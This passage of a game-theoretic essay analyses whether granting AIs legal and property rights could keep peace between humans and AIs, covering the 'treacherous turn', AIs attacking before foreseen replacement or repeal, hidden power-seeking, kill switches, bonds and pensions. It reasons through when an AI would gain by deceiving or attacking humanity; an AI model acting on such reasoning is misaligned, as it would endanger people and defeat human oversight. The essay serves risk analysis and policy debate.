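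This protection weakens if AIs come to need people less as they grow stronger. Suppose war today would destroy half of all income and each side has an even chance of winning. Humans could then expect 25 percent of peacetime income by fighting now. Suppose a later AI would have a 95 percent chance of winning, and would need people so little that war would destroy only 5 percent of income. That AI could expect about 90 percent by fighting, so any settlement it accepted would leave humans no more than about 10 percent. Very patient humans would attack now, because the 25 percent they could expect from war is more than they could get from a later settlement.

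Salib and Goldstein come close to accepting this elsewhere in the article. They oppose giving AIs a right to improve themselves because, if humans expected AIs to become much more powerful, the other rights humans had granted them could become less credible. Mutually beneficial trade alone therefore does not remove the danger.

### A war that comes later and costs more

Salib and Goldstein consider the objection that giving AIs rights would only postpone a war. While humans kept the peace, a moderately powerful AI could use its earnings to gain power until it no longer had any reason to cooperate, and then attack. Humans might have won an earlier war and learned not to build such systems again, but they would have no hope of winning the later one.

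Salib and Goldstein reply that their model predicts war almost immediately without AI rights, so at worst rights delay it. By the model's payoffs, even a short delay would make rights worthwhile, because immediate mutual attack gives humans a payoff of 1,000, and 334 days of trade would give them more than that even if they then lost everything.

But that scale treats the end of humanity as no more than the end of further income. People who care mainly about survival would make a different comparison. Let q₁ be humanity's chance of surviving an immediate war, q₂ its chance of surviving a later one, and r the chance that rights lead to permanent peace. Rights improve the odds of survival if

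r + (1 − r)q₂ > q₁.

If humans have an even chance in an early war and no chance in a later one, rights help only if the chance of permanent peace is above 50 percent. If humans would certainly lose the early war too, any chance of permanent peace is an improvement. Salib and Goldstein expect rights to reduce risk overall, but they do not estimate these probabilities. The case for rights would also be weaker if war could plausibly be avoided without them.

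In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a similar danger, which he called the "treacherous turn." An AI with goals that conflict with ours might cooperate while it was weak, because people would stop it if it resisted openly. Once it was strong enough, it would attack without warning.

An AI could have good reason to wait in this way. Suppose trade brings it 3 per round and victory would bring 5 per round forever. With a 50 percent chance of winning, it could expect 2.5 per round from attacking, so it does better to trade and has no reason yet to break a contract. If its chance later rises to 95 percent, it can expect 4.75 per round from attacking and does better to attack.

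Years of honest trade are weak evidence that an AI will stay peaceful, because an AI that will always prefer trade and one that is waiting to grow stronger could behave the same way. Salib and Goldstein hope that repeated dealings will build trust. Those dealings could show that an AI keeps its contracts under present conditions, but not what it would do once it could easily win a conflict with humans. The AI might also know before humans did that it was close to that point, so humans could lose their chance to respond.

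### Replacement and repeal

Humans can also end the exchange by choice. A developer could replace an AI with a newer system, and the law might not prevent this even if it protected the old system from deletion. Salib and Goldstein note that a company could keep an old system in existence but give nearly all its computers to a successor with more acceptable goals. With contract rights, the old system could try to rent computers elsewhere, but it would still have to compete with its successor for customers.

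An AI can often foresee its replacement, because developers retire models regularly and sometimes announce the date. A system that expects to be obsolete in two years cannot wait five years to become strong enough to win. Frequent replacement could therefore prevent a treacherous turn by any one system, but it would also leave that system with less to lose by attacking early.

Repeal is harder to predict. Elections have known dates, but an accident or attack could turn people against AI rights at any time. Salib and Goldstein expect that if some AIs did something frightening, such as a failed attempt to disempower humanity, people would unite against sharing the world with AIs. They offer this as reassurance that rights granted early could be reversed, but it also gives an AI reason to doubt that its rights will last. Monteiro and Debs cite research by Dale Copeland suggesting that trade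 supports peace only when states do not fear that their partners will cut them off.

A peaceful AI would find the risk of repeal especially hard to control if all AI systems could lose their rights because of one system's behavior. Suppose there are 20 independent AI systems, each with a 1 percent chance per year of causing an incident that leads to repeal. The chance of repeal is about 18 percent a year, close to the limit of just under 20 percent that a perfectly patient daily trader can accept. With 22 such systems, the risk would pass that limit, even if 21 of them had never broken a contract.

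## What could keep cooperation going near the end?

Both sides can foresee the date of some of these endings, and a foreseen last round can undo cooperation from the start. Game theorists have found several conditions under which rational players cooperate anyway, but mostly in games where cheating in the last round brings a small gain. In the last round of Salib and Goldstein's game, trade is worth 3 and attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 5,000, so anything that keeps cooperation going has to outweigh a gain of 4,997. Suppose, as before, that both players are perfectly patient and keep what they have already earned.

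### Doubt about the other player

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed that a small doubt about the other player can sustain cooperation until near a known end. In their main model, one player thinks there is a small chance that the other always plays tit for tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the opponent's last move. If the other player is actually self-interested, it does best to imitate tit for tat for most of the game, because cheating would reveal its self-interest and both would cheat from then on. The first player can risk cooperating too, because it can stop after being cheated once.

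The number of rounds with cheating has an upper limit that depends on θ but not on the length of the game. With the payoffs of the goods game without courts, the equilibria that are best for the players have no cheating until at most 6/θ + 3 rounds remain. If θ is 1 percent, that is 603 rounds, so two traders who expected 10,000 rounds would deal honestly in at least the first 9,397. Andreoni and Miller tested this model experimentally in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted behavior well.

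Even a remote doubt can keep players cooperating until near the end. Both may know that neither is committed to tit for tat, but if one is unsure whether the other knows this, each has a reason to keep pretending to be committed.

Tit for tat doesn't work against an attack that destroys the player using it. For Salib and Goldstein's game, suppose instead that each side sees a probability of θ that the other would never attack, even in the last round. Self-interested players can then keep the peace until a final stretch, in which each attacks with a probability of about 0.06 percent per round. At that rate, waiting one more round is as good as attacking, because the payoff of 3 from trade just offsets the risk that the opponent strikes first. The stretch lasts about ln(1/θ)/0.0006 rounds, however long the exchange is.

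| Chance that the other side would never attack | Length of the dangerous stretch | With daily trade |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 176 rounds | 6 months |
| 50% | 1,155 rounds | 3.2 years |
| 10% | 3,838 rounds | 10.5 years |
| 1% | 7,675 rounds | 21 years |

With a θ of 10 percent, an exchange of 10,000 rounds would therefore begin with more than 6,000 peaceful ones. Immediate war would not be an equilibrium. If every self-interested player attacked in round 1, a player who traded in that round and survived would know that its opponent was peaceful. It could then trade until the last round and attack in that round, for a total of 34,997. Trading in round 1 is worth the risk if θ is above about 3.2 percent.

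This is a better result than the size of the prize would suggest, but it only delays the war, since two self-interested players would still fight before the end. The delay also depends on a belief that some players would give up 4,997 on the last day. If developers managed to train some AI systems never to attack, that belief would be reasonable, and it would restrain people even when they dealt with systems in which the training had failed.

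### Doubt about the date

Players may also be unsure when the game will end, and a very small doubt can sustain cooperation in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games when the Number of Stages is Not Commonly Known*, proved that cooperation is possible even if the players know the number of rounds to within a fixed margin and nearly always know it exactly.

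*Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* reports a 2012 experiment in which one player in each pair learned the true number of rounds and the other received a number five lower. Neither knew whose number was right. Both knew the game would end, but they had no common last round to reason back from, and many cooperated.

Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, models two partners who each know when they will leave but not when the other will. Working costs a partner P and gives the other R, which is larger. A partner with two rounds left would gain P by shirking now. But the other partner probably expects to stay longer, and will work next round only if nobody shirks in this one. If δ is the chance that a given partner stays for another round, both will work until someone's last round as long as

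δ² ≥ P/R.

If working lowers a partner's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, δ must be at least about 0.71. Cooperation would collapse if the partners announced their dates, so Salmi suggests that employers may do better to tell workers about planned changes privately. When the partners' dates are likely to be the same, the simple strategy stops working, but partners who randomize near the end can still cooperate for most of the game.

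A partner always shirks in the last round before leaving, which does little harm if the other side loses only one round's work. In Salib and Goldstein's game, the equivalent of shirking is war. Suppose humans and AIs each have a last day that only they know, and attack when it comes. Until then, each side does best to trade if the chance that the other will attack that day is at most about 0.06 percent, or 20 percent a year with daily trade. At that limit, peace would last about 2.3 years on average before one side attacked. If both sides expected an attack within a period of 100 rounds, the risk would average 1 percent per round, far above the 0.06 percent limit.

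### Small gains and a reward at the end

The economist Roy Radner suggested in 1980 that players might not bother to cheat for a very small gain. In the goods game without courts, cheating in the last of 10,000 rounds adds 2 to a total of 30,000. A player who ignored gains below 1 percent would stay honest, and cooperation would never start to unravel. But attacking in the last round adds 4,997, or nearly 17 percent. That gain would fall below 1 percent only if the two sides traded once a day for about 456 years.

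Cooperation can also survive a known ending if the last round has two equilibria, one better for both players than the other. The players can plan to finish with the better equilibrium if everyone has cooperated and with the worse one if anyone has cheated. The reward and the punishment are credible because both are equilibria. Salmi credits Benoit and Krishna (1985) with the folk theorem for games of this kind.

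Mutual attack is the only equilibrium in the last round of trade and attack. If both sides kept the 3,000 that peace brings without trade, mutual peace would also be an equilibrium for any prize below 3,003. The prize would have to fall by about 40 percent, which is much easier than cutting it to 3.

### Making an attack less worthwhile

If a failed attack leaves the attacker with nothing, an attack that fails half the time is worth 2,500 on average. In an exchange with no known end, this lowers the discount factor needed for cooperation from 0.9994 to 0.9988. It does not by itself remove the temptation to attack in the last round, since 2,500 is far more than 3. If both sides also kept the 3,000 from peace, a 40 percent chance of failure would be enough to remove it.

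Salib and Goldstein point out that humans would not need a perfect defense. Some campaigners want a global "kill switch," a set of linked procedures for shutting down every copy of a dangerous AI system. Critics doubt this is feasible, but even a switch that worked only sometimes would make an attack riskier for the AI.

Humans could also use an off switch to attack, so a better switch lowers what the AI can expect to gain from attacking but raises humans' chance of winning if they attack. Cooperation can unravel if even one side prefers to attack in the last round, so AIs would need some protection too, such as secure backups. But backups would also make it harder for people to stop a system that had already attacked.

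**Threatening chip production.** Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead hand" system that could cripple the world's production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Destroying a shared resource can hurt both sides, but losing advanced chips might hurt AIs more than humans, because AIs would depend on them heavily while most ordinary computing runs on other hardware. Unlike the threat to stop trading, this threat would not weaken as the exchange neared its end, because carrying it out would leave the winner of a conflict with less to use.

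It has serious drawbacks, however. A false alarm could destroy an industry that peaceful AIs and their customers relied on. The loss to humans would grow as they came to depend on AI systems for medicine, research and other work. An AI might also stockpile chips, or try to disable the system before attacking. And the threat doesn't restrain humans, who would still have 5,000 to gain from attacking a peaceful AI.

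**Duties against gaining power.** Salib and Goldstein would also attach duties to AIs' rights. The law could forbid AIs from improving their own abilities without human oversight, getting better at tasks people still do best, or investing in weapons or political influence. To make violations easier to detect, AIs might have to record how they use computing power and give regulators copies of their weights.

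Rights make these duties enforceable, because an AI that owns property and earns money has something to lose. Courts could fine it or exclude it from some kinds of business. Ordinary damages would be too low, since an AI that secretly gained power might harm nobody at first. Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty on how much the violation helped the AI escape control. They warn that overly harsh penalties could make productive trade impossible.

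The duties would also reduce what humans could buy, because an AI that may not improve at a task cannot sell better work. If the duties cut the gain from trade from 3 to 2 per round and halved the expected prize, the required δ would be 0.9992, slightly lower than the 0.9994 required without them. If they cut the gain by a larger proportion than the prize, peace would be harder to keep. Excluding an AI from business does not punish it on the last day of trade. Duties work best early in the exchange, while they can still prevent an AI from becoming strong.

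### Bonds and deferred pay

Employers face a milder version of the last-round problem with workers who are about to retire. The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed in 1974 that law enforcement officers post a bond, which they would lose for misconduct and otherwise get back at retirement. Edward Lazear argued in 1979 that firms pay older workers more than they produce, so that the prospect of losing this pay gives workers a reason to stay honest until they retire.

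To deter an attack in the last round, a bond would have to be worth at least 4,997 to the attacker, which is everything a side gains in about four and a half years of daily trade. Over 10,000 rounds, each side could build up the bond by setting aside about 17 percent of its gains. The bond would deliberately create the situation in which war destroys part of the attacker's past earnings.

Deciding who should hold the bond is much harder. A human court could not confiscate an AI's money after the AI had defeated humanity. The two sides could not hold each other's bonds either, because an attacker would lose its own bond of 4,997 but keep the other side's bond of the same amount. The holder would have to be a third party that survived the war and that neither side could defeat, and it is hard to think of one in a war between AIs and all of humanity.

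Courts could still collect the bond after an attack that failed. If an attack fails with probability q, a bond that the attacker loses only in that case must be worth at least

[5,000(1 − q) − 3]/q.

The table shows how defenses and bonds could work together.

| Chance that an attack fails | Average prize | Bond needed in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5,000 | No bond is enough |
| 50% | 2,500 | 4,994 |
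| 80% | 1,000 | 1,246 |
| 90% | 500 | 552 |
| 99% | 50 | 47 |

Repaying the bond raises another problem. A retired worker who has collected a pension can do little harm to a former employer, but humans and AIs would still share the same world after the bond was repaid. Both sides would know in advance that the temptation to attack would then return. The bond would therefore have to pay an income for as long as peace lasted, with no final repayment to end the exchange.

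### Overlapping generations

An organization can outlast all of its members. The economist Jacques Crémer showed in 1986 that cooperation can continue indefinitely among people with fixed retirement dates if they retire at different times and new members keep arriving. Younger members work hard because they expect the same from others when they are older. Members in their last period have no reason to work hard, but the organization can keep going without their effort.

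Successive AI models could overlap in this way. A model that traded every day for two years would gain 2,190 in total, so with no other income it would do better to attack on its first day. A pension paid out of later models' trade could remove that incentive if it were worth at least 2,810 to the model at the start and 4,997 on its last working day. Later models would have a reason to pay as long as each expected a pension in turn.

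An organization can tolerate an idle member, as Crémer's does, but not a final attack. Younger models with years of trade ahead would have a reason to stop an older one that tried. If they reduced its chance of success to 10 percent, an attack would be worth 500, and the pension would need to be worth only 497, or about five and a half months of gains. This assumes the younger models side with humans, but they might join the attack if it offered them more than trade did.

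A model whose successors share its goals already has a stake in their future trade with humans. For any other model, a pension would encourage cooperation only if that model benefited from it, so somebody would have to keep running the model or spend the money on its goals.

The arrangement also works only if no one can foresee a last generation. If everyone expected a future model never to become obsolete, that model would have no reason to pay pensions to earlier models. The last generation relying on those pensions would then have no reason to keep the peace, and cooperation could unravel one generation at a time.

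### Would AIs protect human property to protect their own?

All of these measures are meant to prolong the value of dealing with humans. Some writers instead expect AIs to keep the peace because the AIs would want to preserve the legal order itself.

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett argues for giving AIs rights before they are strong enough to take over. Without rights, an AI with unwanted goals has a strong reason to hide them from its owner, and humans would have to keep finding new ways to monitor AIs as they became more capable. An AI with rights could pursue its goals openly. Barnett gives the example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If its abilities were roughly human-level, it would probably get more paperclips by working and buying them than by stealing them and risking deactivation. Barnett sees rights as a complement to technical controls.

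A commenter objects that an AI would have a reason to deceive people whatever limits the law set. An AI that could own property might still gain by secretly releasing a virus, since AIs do not get sick. In the commenter's example, human deaths would double the AI's wealth, but it has a 40 percent chance of getting caught and losing everything. Its expected wealth is still 1.2 times what it has now. Barnett replies that laws can give most AIs better reasons to cooperate than to do harm, though not those that value harm for its own sake. That depends on the chance of detection, which would have to be above 50 percent in this example and may fall as AIs become more capable.

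Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs would leave people's land, shares and other assets alone, because seizing them would make every other owner fear losing theirs. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. The argument would still apply after human labor had lost all its value, since people could live entirely on income from their assets. Assadi compares this to Alaska, whose property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the Constitution and take it, but then nobody's property would seem safe.

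The argument fits the same framework as trade. Let W be what an AI expects to gain from owning property and dealing with other AIs, and x the fraction of W that it would lose if a seizure of human property damaged trust. Seizing property worth 5,000 would lose the AI more than it gained if xW is more than 5,000. If W is 1 million, x only has to exceed 0.5 percent. As the AI economy grew, the value of human property would shrink relative to what AIs stood to lose by seizing it. Assadi's mechanism could therefore deter seizure more strongly even as the gains from trading with humans faded.

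In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Filan suggested that AIs could draw a simple line between AIs that still did useful work and humans, who did not. Assadi answered that AIs would expect to cross that line themselves. If newer models keep replacing older ones, every model will eventually own property without being useful to anyone, and it will not want a rule that lets others take that property. Models therefore have a reason to care how the previous generation is treated, even if they do not share its goals.

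The most capable AIs might have no such fear. Assadi thinks they would still depend on weaker AIs, which might refuse to work for the same wages after seeing humans lose everything. Filan noted that the strongest AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi replied that computers are easier to wreck than land, so the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their own data centers.

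*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, argues that x could be zero. People who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that the farmer steals from people, and AIs could likewise respect each other's property while taking everything from humans. They might inspect one another's minds to check that they were trustworthy, or jointly build a new AI to represent them all. Humans could not safely join such agreements because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

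Assadi doubts that AIs will find coordination so easy. Neural networks are hard to understand, even for the AIs that run on them. One party could hide a flaw in an AI built to enforce a treaty, and weaker AIs might be no better than humans at finding it. If AIs still have to judge each other by past behavior, a record of seizing property will count against an AI. Assadi also notes that Amazon is far better at coordination than someone selling ice cream on a beach, yet the seller's property is safe. But the seller and Amazon's managers are all human and live under the same government, which could punish any of them.

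The historical evidence is mixed. After Russia's Bolshevik government seized land and factories, industrial output fell by about 80 percent and the grain harvest by about 40 percent, according to Assadi. The country was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures cannot explain all of the decline. In the United States, Andrew Jackson's government broke treaties with the Cherokees and took their land. Assadi argues that this was a damaging mistake, because other tribes then had little reason to trust American offers. But the settlers still trusted their own property rights. They distinguished their own land from Native Americans' land, much as the objection expects AIs to distinguish their own property from humans'.

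A single breach could weaken a norm that protects everyone. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, and that one seizure would make the next more likely. With 100 independent AIs, the chance of at least one seizure would be about 39 percent. Assadi found this concerning, but thought AIs might police one another to protect the system.

Assadi puts the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 percent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not. Much of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that one AI quickly becomes powerful enough to need nobody else, and so has no other owners to worry about. Assadi also expects wars and revolutions to continue and some people to lose property in them. Thomas Jefferson's policy toward the Cherokees, which Assadi considers economically rational though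 not necessarily just, would have left them farms but taken most of their land.
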